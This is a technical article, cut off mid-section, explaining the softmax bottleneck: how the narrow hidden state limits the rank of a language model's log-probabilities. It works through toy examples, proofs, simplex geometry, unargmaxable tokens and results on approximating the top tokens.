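# The softmax bottleneck: rank limits of the linear output layer in language models

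## The output layer of a language model

The softmax bottleneck is a limit on the probability distributions that a language model can produce. A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In almost every such model, the last step multiplies a vector by a matrix and applies a function called the softmax to the result. The vector typically has between several hundred and several thousand coordinates, while there are tens or hundreds of thousands of possible next pieces. With so few coordinates, the model cannot vary all the probabilities independently, so there are some distributions it cannot produce. This restriction can be detected in the model's outputs. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used it to estimate the number of coordinates in a commercial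 model's vector from the probabilities its provider returned to customers.

### From context to hidden state

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The vocabulary size, V, is the number of tokens on the list. Given the sequence of tokens so far, called the context, the model assigns each of the V tokens a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers* gives the example of the probability that "fish" follows the context "Thanks for all the".

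A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of d numbers that it looks up in a table with V rows. The number d is called the hidden dimension. Each layer then computes an update from the vector and adds it back, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Every position in the text has its own stream. Attention heads move information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one, so the stream at the last position can draw on the whole context. Each layer's input and output both have d numbers, so designers can stack dozens of layers.

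After the last layer, the model applies one more normalization, a nonlinear rescaling step. The result is the final hidden state h, a vector of d numbers. The output layer has no other input, so anything the earlier layers have computed about the next token can reach it only through h.

### From hidden state to probabilities

The output layer holds a matrix W with V rows and d columns, the unembedding matrix. Row i belongs to token i. Multiplying that row by h, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products gives the token's score, or logit:

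zᵢ = wᵢ · h, or for all tokens at once, z = Wh.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

In the literature, "LM head" usually means the whole output layer, and W is also called the "output embedding" or "softmax matrix".

In a toy model with d = 2 and V = 3, the tokens "help", "food" and "fish" have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in W. If the context "Thanks for all the" leads to h = (1, 1), the logits are 1, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are about 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 12.83, so "fish" gets a probability of 0.576 and the other two get 0.212 each.

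Now subtract 1 from every logit, which leaves 0, 0 and 1. The exponentials become 1, 1 and 2.72, and the probabilities come out exactly as before. This holds for any constant c, since

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(c) exp(zᵢ) / (exp(c) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢ.

The softmax thus ignores the overall level of the logits and responds only to their differences. Taking logarithms makes this explicit:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

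The subtracted term depends only on the context, so each log-probability is a logit minus a constant shared by every token. This constant cancels in the log-odds between two tokens, which are therefore linear in the hidden state: log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h. It also means that the probabilities determine the logits only up to an unknown constant. The usual way to remove the constant is to subtract the mean over the vocabulary from each log-probability, which gives the centred log-probabilities. In the toy example these are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, the same as the centred logits.

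Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the distribution, whereas adding a constant to all of them does not. Doubling the logits in the toy model raises the probability of "fish" from 0.576 to 0.787. Users scale up the logits in this way when they lower a model's "temperature", the number that divides all logits before the softmax.

Training adjusts W and all the layers below it to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. In lecture slides on language models, Heintz (2026) derives this loss from the goal of maximizing the probability of the training data. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss (with natural logarithms), so a perplexity of 20 means the model does as well on average as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. In the toy model, if "fish" comes next, the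 loss for that prediction is 0.551 and the perplexity is 1.74.

### Rank, singular values and numerical rank

The bottleneck is a statement about many contexts taken together, and its language is that of matrices. Give the toy model three contexts, with hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and write the logits in a table:

| | help | food | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| context 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| context 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
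| context 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The third column is the sum of the first two, so the score of "fish" in any context can be computed from the scores of "help" and "food". The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Counting linearly independent rows gives the same number. This three-by-three table has rank 2. Adding more contexts would not raise the rank, because each new row would be computed from two coordinates of h using the same W. In general, logits computed this way from d coordinates form a table of rank at most d.

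Singular values measure how much each independent direction contributes to a matrix, whereas rank only counts the directions. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices, each with rows that are all multiples of a single pattern. The singular value decomposition uses patterns that are at right angles to one another, and the singular values are the sizes of the resulting pieces, in descending order. For the table above they are 3, 1 and 0. The piece of size 3 follows the pattern (1, 1, 2), in which all three scores rise or fall together. The piece of size 1 follows the pattern (1, −1, 0), in which the scores for "help" and "food" move by equal amounts in opposite directions and the score for "fish" stays the same. The rank equals the number of nonzero singular values.

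The singular values of measured data are rarely exactly zero. Suppose that rounding turns the 2 in the bottom right corner into 2.001. The third column is no longer exactly the sum of the other two, so the matrix strictly has rank 3. Its singular values are about 3.0007, 1 and 0.0003, but the last comes from the rounding and can be ignored. Numerical rank is the number of singular values clearly above rounding error, which is still 2 for this matrix.

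The separation is clearer in some data than in others. If the values had been 3, 1 and 0.4, there would be no obvious threshold, and the numerical rank would depend on the one chosen. Language models tend to show a clearer separation. When Finlayson and colleagues collected outputs from models of known width and plotted the singular values in order, the values dropped sharply at position d.

### How large d and V are in practice

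Real models have the same structure as the toy, but very different proportions. The dimensions of GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) and Llama-3.1-8B (Meta, 2024) come from *VASAE* (2026), an interpretability paper that runs experiments on both. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the same width and vocabulary size for both of its open-weight models. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the widths of two more open-weight models, Flash and the larger Pro. It rounds their vocabulary size to 128K; the exact default in NVIDIA's configuration class for DeepSeek-V4 is 129,280. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

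| Model | d | V | d/V | Entries in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 1.5% | 39 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 3.2% | 525 million |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 201,088 | 1.4% | 579 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 129,280 | 3.2% | 530 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 129,280 | 5.5% | 927 million |

Even the widest of these models has 18 tokens for every coordinate of the hidden state, and gpt-oss has 70. Adding parameters has not by itself closed the gap between d and V. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as GPT-2 small, but its ratio of d to V is slightly lower because the vocabulary grew fourfold while the width grew slightly less. The two gpt-oss models have the same ratio, although the larger has more than five times as many parameters. The extra parameters went into more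 layers and more experts (parallel sub-networks of which each token uses only a few), neither of which widens h.

DeepSeek-V4 carries four vectors of width d through its layers side by side instead of a single residual stream, using a scheme called mHC with an expansion factor of 4. The bottleneck depends only on the width of the vector that W multiplies, so a wider stream does not loosen the limit if the model merges it back to d numbers before the output layer.

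### Why designers keep the layer narrow

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, describe most language models as feature extractors for a classifier whose classes are the tokens. Classifiers normally end with a linear map followed by a softmax, which is harmless in most uses. For example, a network that sorts photographs into ten categories has far more features than classes, so the rank limit has no effect. Language modelling is unusual because the classes far outnumber the features.

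Making h as wide as the vocabulary would remove the rank limit, but it would require far too many parameters. With d = V, the matrix W of gpt-oss would have 201,088² entries, or about 40 billion, instead of 579 million. The input embedding table would be just as large, and so would every square matrix inside the layers that maps the residual stream to itself. Even at its present size, the output layer requires substantial computation because the model uses all of W for every token it generates. OpenAI counts 5.13 billion active parameters per token in gpt-oss-120b and 3.61 billion in gpt-oss-20b, of which W makes up about 11% and 16%, respectively.

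A narrow layer also helps a model generalize from limited data. Most long contexts occur only once in the training text, so the model cannot learn a separate distribution for each. Two tokens with similar rows in W receive similar scores in every context, so what the model learns about one carries over to the other.

Designers of smaller models often save parameters by using one matrix as both the input embedding table and W, a technique called weight tying or tied embeddings. This works because both have the shape V by d, with one row per token. Press and Wolf recommended weight tying in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016). They found that it lowered the perplexity of several recurrent language models, the type that preceded transformers, and that it could shrink translation models to less than half their size without harming performance. GPT-2 and many later models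 use tied embeddings.

How common tying is depends on the size of the model. Jurafsky and Martin present it in *Transformers* as the more common choice. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that separate matrices are now more common among models with many billions of parameters, such as Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3. The Qwen3 family uses tied matrices in models up to 4 billion parameters and separate ones from 8 billion upwards. Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in small models, which largely explains the pattern. The two embedding matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a small research model, but about 9% in the 2.8-billion version and 1% in gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's figure for the two matrices together in gpt-oss-120b, 1.16 billion parameters, is twice the size of W, so that model does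 not tie them either.

Tying may also have a drawback. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open research model, and measured how closely the shared matrix resembled each of the two separate ones after the best linear alignment. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.72 with the output matrix and 0.53 with the input matrix. The shared matrix had become mostly an output matrix, so the first layers had to work with embeddings better suited to output. The two versions were trained on different editions of the dataset, which may have affected the comparison. But the bias toward the output matrix shrank when the researchers amplified the training signal from the input side, which is better evidence that an imbalance between the input and output signals causes it.

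Weight tying changes the values in W but not its shape, so tied and untied models with the same d and V have the same limit on rank.

The same goes for changes to the architecture of the hidden layers. Researchers have put much effort into new designs for these layers, some of which use no attention. Godey and Artzi observe that the designs they consider all still end in one linear map and a softmax. Finlayson and colleagues note that their argument about the limit holds for any neural network that produces h.

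## Why the rank of the log-probabilities is limited

The limit comes from the dimensions of a single matrix product. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) derived and named it in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They showed in a few lines of linear algebra that if a model's width d is too small, no choice of parameters can make its next-token distribution exactly right in every context.

### The language as a matrix

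Yang and colleagues treat a language as a list of N contexts, each with its own true probabilities for the V tokens that could come next. Three matrices describe the problem:

- H has N rows and d columns. Row i is the final hidden state hᵢ that the model computes for context i.
- W is the unembedding matrix, with V rows and d columns.
- A is the log-probability matrix of the language itself, with N rows and V columns. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is the logarithm of the true probability of token j in context i.

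The product HWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped, contains the model's logits for all contexts. Like the toy model's table of logits, it has rank at most d, however many contexts and tokens there are.

A model whose logits equalled A would be exactly right, because exponentiating the log-probabilities gives back the probabilities, which already sum to 1. Other logits would do just as well, since the softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row. Yang and colleagues collect all these alternatives in a set called F(A), which contains every matrix of the form

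A′ = A + λ1ᵀ,

where λ is any column of N numbers and 1 is the column of V ones. The second term adds λᵢ to every entry in row i.

Every member of F(A) therefore yields the true distribution. The converse also holds. Suppose that some logit matrix A′ yields the true probabilities p. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so for any two tokens j and k in context i,

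A′ᵢⱼ − A′ᵢₖ = log(pᵢⱼ / pᵢₖ) = Aᵢⱼ − Aᵢₖ.

Rearranging gives A′ᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ = A′ᵢₖ − Aᵢₖ. Within each row, A′ and A differ by the same amount at every token, so A′ is A with a constant added to each row and belongs to F(A).

The ranks of any two matrices A₁ and A₂ in F(A) differ by at most one. Each row of A₁ is the matching row of A₂ plus a multiple of the all-ones row, so it is a linear combination of the rows of A₂ and the all-ones row. Therefore rank(A₁) ≤ rank(A₂) + 1. Swapping A₁ and A₂ gives rank(A₂) ≤ rank(A₁) + 1.

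A model that is right in every context must have HWᵀ in F(A). Every matrix in F(A) has rank at least rank(A) − 1, whereas HWᵀ has rank at most d. This gives the corollary that Yang and colleagues call the softmax bottleneck:

If d < rank(A) − 1, then whatever the model's parameters, its distribution differs from the true one in at least one context.

The rank limit still applies if a language allows infinitely many contexts, because a model that cannot match the true next-token distributions for some finite set of contexts cannot match them for all contexts.

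### The bound of d + 1 on a model's outputs

The corollary concerns a true distribution that nobody can observe in full. The same algebra bounds the log-probabilities that a model produces, and these are observable. Let ℓᵢ be the logarithm of the softmax denominator in context i. The model's log-probability matrix is then

Â = HWᵀ − ℓ1ᵀ.

The first term has rank at most d. All rows of the second are multiples of the all-ones row, so it has rank 1. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so Â has rank at most d + 1. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, add that the second term can also lower the rank, by at most one.

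The toy model with d = 2 reaches the bound. Its logits in the three contexts were (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), a table of rank 2. The log-probabilities are

| | help | food | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| context 1 | −0.862 | −1.862 | −0.862 |
| context 2 | −1.862 | −0.862 | −0.862 |
| context 3 | −1.551 | −1.551 | −0.551 |

The third row of logits was the sum of the first two, but in the log-probabilities, the third row minus the sum of the first two is about (1.17, 1.17, 1.17). No weighted sum of the first two rows of logits gives a row of equal nonzero numbers, so the all-ones direction is new and raises the rank from 2 to 3.

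Yang and colleagues also measured the rank in a trained model, a recurrent network with d = 400 and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They computed its log-probabilities for the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of newspaper text, and found a numerical rank of 400 on both the validation and test sets.

Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, reached the same bound of d + 1 by showing that every vector of log-probabilities is a linear combination of the d columns of W and the all-ones vector. If the all-ones vector is already a combination of those columns, the bound is d. If the columns of W are not linearly independent, rank(W) replaces d. Some output layers also add a fixed bias to each token's logit. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) shows that this raises the bound to d + 1 for the logits and d + 2 for the log-probabilities.

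### Centring gives the exact condition

The corollary does not cover the case d = rank(A) − 1, where a perfect match is possible if and only if F(A) contains a matrix of that lower rank. The rank of the centred log-probabilities determines whether it does.

Centring removes any constant added to a row, so every member of F(A) has the same centred matrix. This matrix is itself a member, since centring only adds a constant to each row. Centring is also a linear operation on the rows, so it cannot raise the rank. The centred matrix therefore has the lowest rank in F(A).

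Yang and colleagues proved that d must be at least this lowest rank for a match, and that such a d is enough if the network below the output layer can produce any hidden states. Equivalently, a layer of width d can match the language exactly if and only if the centred log-probability matrix has rank at most d. This bound has no extra 1, because subtracting the mean cancels the softmax denominator. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) uses the same cancellation to analyse attention, whose weights also come from a softmax.

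Every row of a centred matrix sums to zero, so its rank can never exceed V − 1. That many dimensions are always enough.

### Contexts that each favour a different token

Some languages need all V − 1. Imagine one with V tokens and V contexts, in which context i gives token i a probability of 0.8 and splits the remaining 0.2 equally among the others. With V = 3 and the tokens in the order "help", "food", "fish", the numbers are:

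| | Probabilities | Log-probabilities | Centred log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| context 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.223, −2.303, −2.303 | 1.386, −0.693, −0.693 |
| context 2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | −2.303, −0.223, −2.303 | −0.693, 1.386, −0.693 |
| context 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | −2.303, −2.303, −0.223 | −0.693, −0.693, 1.386 |

The three centred rows sum to zero, so the third follows from the first two. Those two are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2.

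The two-dimensional toy model can match all three contexts without changing W, whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The required hidden states are (0, −2.079), (−2.079, 0) and (2.079, 2.079), where 2.079 is log 8. The last of these gives logits of 2.079, 2.079 and 4.159. Their exponentials are 8, 8 and 64, which normalize to probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

One dimension is too few even for the first two contexts. With d = 1, each token has a single number w, the hidden state is a single number h, and the log-odds between "food" and "fish" are (w_food − w_fish)h. In context 1 these two tokens are equally likely, so either h is zero or w_food equals w_fish. h cannot be zero there, because all three tokens would then be equally likely, so w_food must equal w_fish. But that would make "food" and "fish" equally likely in every context, and in context 2 "food" is eight times as likely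 as "fish".

These two contexts are a counterexample to a stronger version of the theorem. Godey and Artzi state that a perfect match is possible if and only if rank(A) ≤ d + 1. The first two rows of log-probabilities have rank 2, which satisfies this condition for d = 1, yet no one-dimensional model matches them. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The sufficient condition is that the centred matrix has rank at most d, which these two rows fail because they still have rank 2 after centring.

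For general V, the favoured token's log-probability exceeds the others' by L = log(4(V − 1)). The centred matrix has L(1 − 1/V) on the diagonal and −L/V everywhere else. If its rows are summed with weights c₁ to c_V, the entry at token j is L(cⱼ − c̄), where c̄ is the average weight. These entries are all zero only when the weights are equal, so the rows have exactly one linear dependency and the rank is V − 1.

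With V = 10,000, each unfavoured token has a probability of about 0.00002, and L is about 10.6. The diagonal entries of the centred matrix are about 10.6, and the off-diagonal entries are about −0.001. Matching this matrix exactly requires 9,999 dimensions. GPT-2 small has 768 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 7,168, so both would get at least one of these contexts wrong.

### Depth, architecture and training make no difference

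The proof places no condition on H except its width, so it would hold even if the hidden state for each context were chosen freely instead of computed by a network. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) isolates the effect of the bottleneck by fitting free hidden states and a free W directly to a table of distributions. A real network has less freedom, so more layers, a different architecture or longer training can change HWᵀ but cannot raise its rank above d.

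Yang and colleagues tested a design that computes several hidden vectors for each context and averages them before applying W. This leaves the bound unchanged because the average is still one vector of d numbers. Their mixture of softmaxes avoids the bound by averaging the probabilities after the softmax instead.

Kanai and colleagues trace the limit to the exponential function in the softmax. The logarithm of exp(z) is z, so the log-probabilities in a given context are the logits minus a constant shared by all tokens. If the output layer replaced the exponential with another positive function g, the log-probabilities would contain log g(z). When log g(z) is not linear in z, the matrix of log-probabilities can have a rank much higher than d.

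Whether the limit matters for a language depends on the rank of its matrix A. Ganea and colleagues note that a linear layer with a softmax fails to match almost all families of distributions exactly, meaning that the families it can match have measure zero. A table of log-probabilities drawn at random would have as high a rank as its size allows. Natural language is far from random, however, and Yang and colleagues hypothesize that its matrix has a high rank, but their theorem does not prove this.

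### Why the bound applies only to logarithms

The matrix of probabilities has no such bound. Suppose that d = 1 and that the three tokens have w = 0, log 2 and 2 log 2. In three contexts with h = 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials of the logits are (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 4, 16). Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities:

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
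| h = 1 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| h = 2 | 1/21 | 4/21 | 16/21 |

The logits have rank 1 and the log-probabilities rank 2, but the three rows of probabilities are linearly independent, so their matrix has rank 3. A model with a single dimension can produce a full-rank probability matrix for any V, because each row of exponentials consists of the powers of one number, and such rows (a Vandermonde matrix) are linearly independent whenever the numbers differ. For random matrices, *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) proves that almost every rank-2 logit matrix built by its construction gives a probability matrix of full rank.

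The probability matrix can also have a lower rank than the log-probability matrix. If every row is a weighted average of the same two distributions, the probability matrix has rank at most 2, but the log-probability matrix can have rank as high as V. Finding the bottleneck in a model's outputs therefore requires taking logarithms before computing the singular values.

### The softmax as a linear map

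The logarithm also gives the bound a geometric meaning. The possible distributions over V tokens form a shape called the simplex. For three tokens it is a triangle, with one corner for each token and the uniform distribution in the centre. Ordinary addition does not work in the simplex, because two distributions added together sum to 2. But Leinster (2016), in *How the Simplex is a Vector Space*, explains that the interior of the simplex is a vector space under two other operations:

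- To add two distributions, multiply their probabilities token by token and divide by the total. The symbol for this is p ⊕ q.
- To multiply a distribution by a number a, raise every probability to the power a and divide by the total. The symbol for this is a ⊙ p.

The uniform distribution acts as zero, because multiplying every probability by the same number and dividing by the total leaves the distribution unchanged. Statisticians call this structure Aitchison geometry, after John Aitchison, who developed it for data made up of proportions.

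With these operations, the softmax is a linear function. Finlayson, in *The Softmax Function is Linear*, gives the short proof. The exponential turns sums into products and multiples into powers, so

softmax(u + v) = softmax(u) ⊕ softmax(v) and softmax(au) = a ⊙ softmax(u).

Changing the temperature is therefore scalar multiplication: doubling the logits squares the probabilities and renormalizes them.

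Multiplication by W is linear as well, so the whole output layer is a linear map from d coordinates into the simplex. As Finlayson and colleagues conclude, the distributions that a model can produce form a subspace of at most d dimensions, inside a space of V − 1. To see what such a subspace contains, let qₖ be the softmax of column k of W. The model's distribution is then

p = (h₁ ⊙ q₁) ⊕ (h₂ ⊙ q₂) ⊕ … ⊕ (h_d ⊙ q_d).

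Every distribution the model can produce is a renormalized product of powers of the same d distributions. In the toy model, q₁ is (0.422, 0.155, 0.422) and q₂ is (0.155, 0.422, 0.422). For h = (1, 1), multiplying them gives 0.066, 0.066 and 0.178, and dividing by the total gives 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576, the same probabilities as before. Statisticians call a set of distributions with this form an exponential family.

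Centring the log-probabilities gives each point in this space ordinary coordinates. Subtracting the mean log-probability is the same as dividing each probability by the geometric mean of all V probabilities and then taking the logarithm, so statisticians call this the centred log-ratio transform. *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (2026) describes it as a linear one-to-one map from the interior of the simplex onto the vectors that sum to zero, with the softmax as its inverse. The transform therefore maps a d-dimensional subspace of the simplex to an ordinary d-dimensional subspace, and the centred matrix has rank at most d.

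The subspace is usually curved in the original probabilities. With V = 3 and d = 1, it is typically a curve through the centre of the triangle that bends towards a corner at each end. The three distributions in the Vandermonde example lie on one such curve. Because the curve is not straight, three points on it can be linearly independent as ordinary vectors. A bias in the output layer shifts the subspace, so it may not pass through the centre.

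### Positive probabilities and exact equality

The edges and corners of the triangle, where at least one token has probability zero, are not part of this vector space because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The softmax of finite logits is also never exactly zero, whatever the width of the model. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that every true probability is positive. They justify this by saying that natural language is flexible and contains errors. Corpus frequencies violate this assumption because most tokens never follow most contexts.

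A more serious limitation of the theorem is that it concerns only exact equality, so rank alone does not measure how wrong a narrow model must be. In the example with 10,000 tokens, suppose that each context gave its favoured token a probability of 0.00011 instead of 0.8. All the distributions would then be almost uniform, so a model that always returned the uniform distribution would be almost right. The centred matrix would still have rank 9,999, because L only has to differ from zero.

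Ganea and colleagues apply the Eckart–Young theorem, by which the smallest possible squared error of a rank-d approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values it leaves out. In the example with 0.8, the centred matrix has 9,999 singular values, all equal to L. A model with d = 768 leaves out at least 9,231 of them, so its squared error on the centred log-probabilities is at least 92% of the error of uniform guessing.

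But this measure gives great weight to rare tokens, as Ganea and colleagues point out. Lowering a probability from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 changes its logarithm by as much as lowering one from 0.8 to 0.08. Godey and Artzi prove that if the measure instead considers only the most likely token, two dimensions are enough to bring that token's probability as close to its true value as desired, for any vocabulary size.

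For the 10,000 contexts, one way to do this is to space the rows of W evenly around a circle of radius 1 and point each hidden state at its favoured token. A hidden state with a length of about 10.5 million gives that token a probability of exactly 0.8. Its two neighbours on the circle receive nearly all of the remaining 0.2, about 0.0998 each, while tokens on the far side have log-probabilities near −21 million. This model would always rank the favoured token first and give it the right probability, but its cross-entropy loss would be about 2.1 million, compared with 9.21 for uniform guessing and 2.34 for an exact match.

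## Which next-token distributions are out of reach

The rank limit guarantees that a narrow model gets some distribution wrong, but it doesn't determine where the errors occur. If a program always picks the most probable token, the model only has to rank the right token first. If the program samples, the model needs good probabilities for all the plausible tokens, and a perfect training loss requires correct probabilities for all V tokens in the vocabulary. The width needed to meet these requirements differs greatly.

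### The most likely token

Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to rank the most likely token first in every context and approximate its probability. The rows of W can be any distinct points on a circle of radius 1, since each row then has a larger dot product with itself than with any other row. The hidden state for a context is α times the row of its most likely token. At α = 0 every token has probability 1/V, and as α grows, the chosen token's probability approaches 1. The true probability of the most likely token is at least 1/V, so some α brings the model's probability as close to it as desired. One dimension is too few, because each token then has a single number in W, and only the tokens with the largest and smallest numbers can come first.

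In the example with 10,000 contexts, the circle needed an enormously long hidden state and gave the favoured token's neighbours far too much probability. Both problems shrink quickly as the width grows. For a rough calculation, suppose that the 10,000 rows have length 1 and point in random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. The rows are then nearly perpendicular, with dot products of around 0.036 in size. A hidden state of length 10.7 along the favoured token's row gives that token a probability of 0.8, and roughly two thirds of the others land within a factor of 1.5 of their target of 0.00002. The cross-entropy loss is about 2.36, against 2.34 for an exact match. Yet the squared error on the centred log-probabilities is about 13 times that of uniform guessing, because thousands of tiny probabilities are each somewhat off. These errors barely affect the loss because each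 of those tokens almost never comes next.

### Tokens that can never come first

Godey and Artzi could choose W to suit their proof, whereas a trained model has whatever W training produced. Suppose that the toy model gains a fourth token, "and", with the row (0.7, 0.7). This row is a weighted average of the other three:

(0.7, 0.7) = 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 1).

The logit of "and" is then the same weighted average of the other three logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Whatever the hidden state, at least one of "help", "food" and "fish" is at least as probable as "and". The probability of "and" can reach at most 0.252, and "fish" then has 0.299.

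The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, which for these three rows is a triangle. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey proved in *Stolen Probability* (2020) that a token whose row lies inside the hull of the other rows can never be the most probable one. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) calls such a token unargmaxable, after "argmax", the operation that picks the largest entry. If a token's row lies outside the hull, some plane separates it from all the other rows, and a hidden state perpendicular to that plane makes the token the most probable.

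Demeter and colleagues looked for the effect in small recurrent language models by comparing the probabilities of interior tokens with those from a smoothed n-gram model, which predicts words from counts of short sequences. They found that the neural models gave interior tokens too little probability, though the effect began to fade as they raised d to 200. Their test for interior tokens was approximate. When they checked it in ten dimensions, nearly every token it flagged was truly interior, but it found only 68% of the interior tokens. The test also did not account for any bias in the output layer.

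Grivas and colleagues built a search that gives a definite answer and allows for a bias b. A quick first stage tries to find a hidden state that puts a given token t on top:

1. Start with h equal to the token's own row.
2. If some other token i wins, reflect h across the plane on which i and t tie, so that t now beats i.
3. Repeat until t wins or the steps run out.

Most tokens win quickly, which proves that they can come first. The rest go to a slower exact test. For t to beat i, h must satisfy the linear inequality

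(wᵢ − wₜ) · h + (bᵢ − bₜ) < 0,

and there is one such inequality for every other token. A linear programming solver looks for the largest ball of hidden states that satisfies them all, with every coordinate of h between −100 and 100. If there is no such ball, the token is unargmaxable. The range matters only when the layer has a bias. Without one, doubling h leaves the ranking unchanged, so a token that can come first can do so at any scale.

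The search found unargmaxable tokens in 13 of the 143 translation models and in none of the 7 language models. These tokens were rare and mostly noise, so Grivas and colleagues do not expect them to harm translation quality.

The geometry would lead us to expect this. On a line, only two points can be corners of the convex hull, but in hundreds of dimensions nearly every point in a random cloud is one. The search covered models with widths from 256 to 1,024, and many current models are several times wider. It establishes only that some hidden state would put a token first, and the network may never compute that hidden state.

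### The probabilities of the top m tokens

Samplers usually draw from more than one candidate, so the output layer must also be able to give the m most likely tokens the right probabilities. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a randomly initialized W can do this for rather large m. Their experiments on random and trained matrices support the theory. They also derive an upper bound on how many probabilities any trained W can specify. In their view, the results cast doubt on whether the bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

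In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) prove a related result for targets that split the probability evenly among k tokens and give the rest nothing. If the width d is at least 2k, a single W can approximate every such target as closely as desired, whichever k tokens it favours, though finite logits can never produce the exact zeros. The result covers k up to 384 at the width of GPT-2 small, 1,440 for gpt-oss and 3,584 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

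The theorem relies on a classical family of shapes called cyclic polytopes, and polynomials show why they work. Give each token its own number t and the row (t, t², …, t²ᵏ). The token's logit is then a polynomial of degree 2k evaluated at t, and the hidden state holds the coefficients. To single out k tokens, with numbers t₁ to tₖ, choose the polynomial

−α (t − t₁)² (t − t₂)² … (t − tₖ)².

The function is zero at the chosen tokens and negative at all others. The hidden state can't represent its constant term, but adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. As α grows, the probability of every other token goes to zero.

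With five tokens numbered 1 to 5, for example, four dimensions are enough to split nearly all the probability evenly between any two. For tokens 2 and 4, the polynomial −α(t − 2)²(t − 4)², where t is the token number, gives the logits −9α, 0, −α, 0 and −9α. At α = 5, tokens 2 and 4 each get probability 0.498 and token 3 gets 0.003.

The same construction also handles uneven splits, which Zucchet and colleagues' theorem does not cover. Adding a second polynomial sets the ratios between the k chosen tokens if it passes through their desired log-probabilities. Its degree is at most k − 1, so it needs no extra dimensions. Changing α then sets the total probability left for the other tokens. In principle, a layer with d = 2k can therefore give any k tokens any positive probabilities that sum to less than 1. It has much less control over how the remainder is divided among the other tokens, and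 one of those tokens may receive most of it.

No real model could use this W. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and powers up to 768, the entries would differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude or the tokens would be too close together to tell apart. Results for random matrices are therefore more relevant to practice. Zucchet and colleagues prove a second theorem in which W is random and the hidden states may contain small errors. The required width is then proportional to k log(V/k) instead of k. For 100 tokens out of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,256, the logarithm is about 7.

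All of this assumes that the layers below can produce any hidden state the output layer needs. Zucchet and colleagues also study the opposite case, in which the hidden states are fixed random directions and only W can adapt. They build W as a sum with one term per context, each raising the logits of that context's k equally likely next tokens. Because the hidden states are not exactly perpendicular, the terms for other contexts add noise to these logits. With n contexts, the variance of this noise is about nk/(dV), so W can handle a number of contexts proportional to dV/k before the noise becomes too large to distinguish the right tokens. Up to logarithmic factors, no other choice of W does better. An output layer can therefore store about a hundredth as many contexts if each has 100 equally likely next tokens instead of one.

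### Several likely tokens at once

Chang and McCallum argued in 2022 that the bottleneck prevents models from representing distributions with several separate peaks. As Godey and Artzi summarize the argument, a single hidden state cannot be close to the rows of all the possible next words at once.

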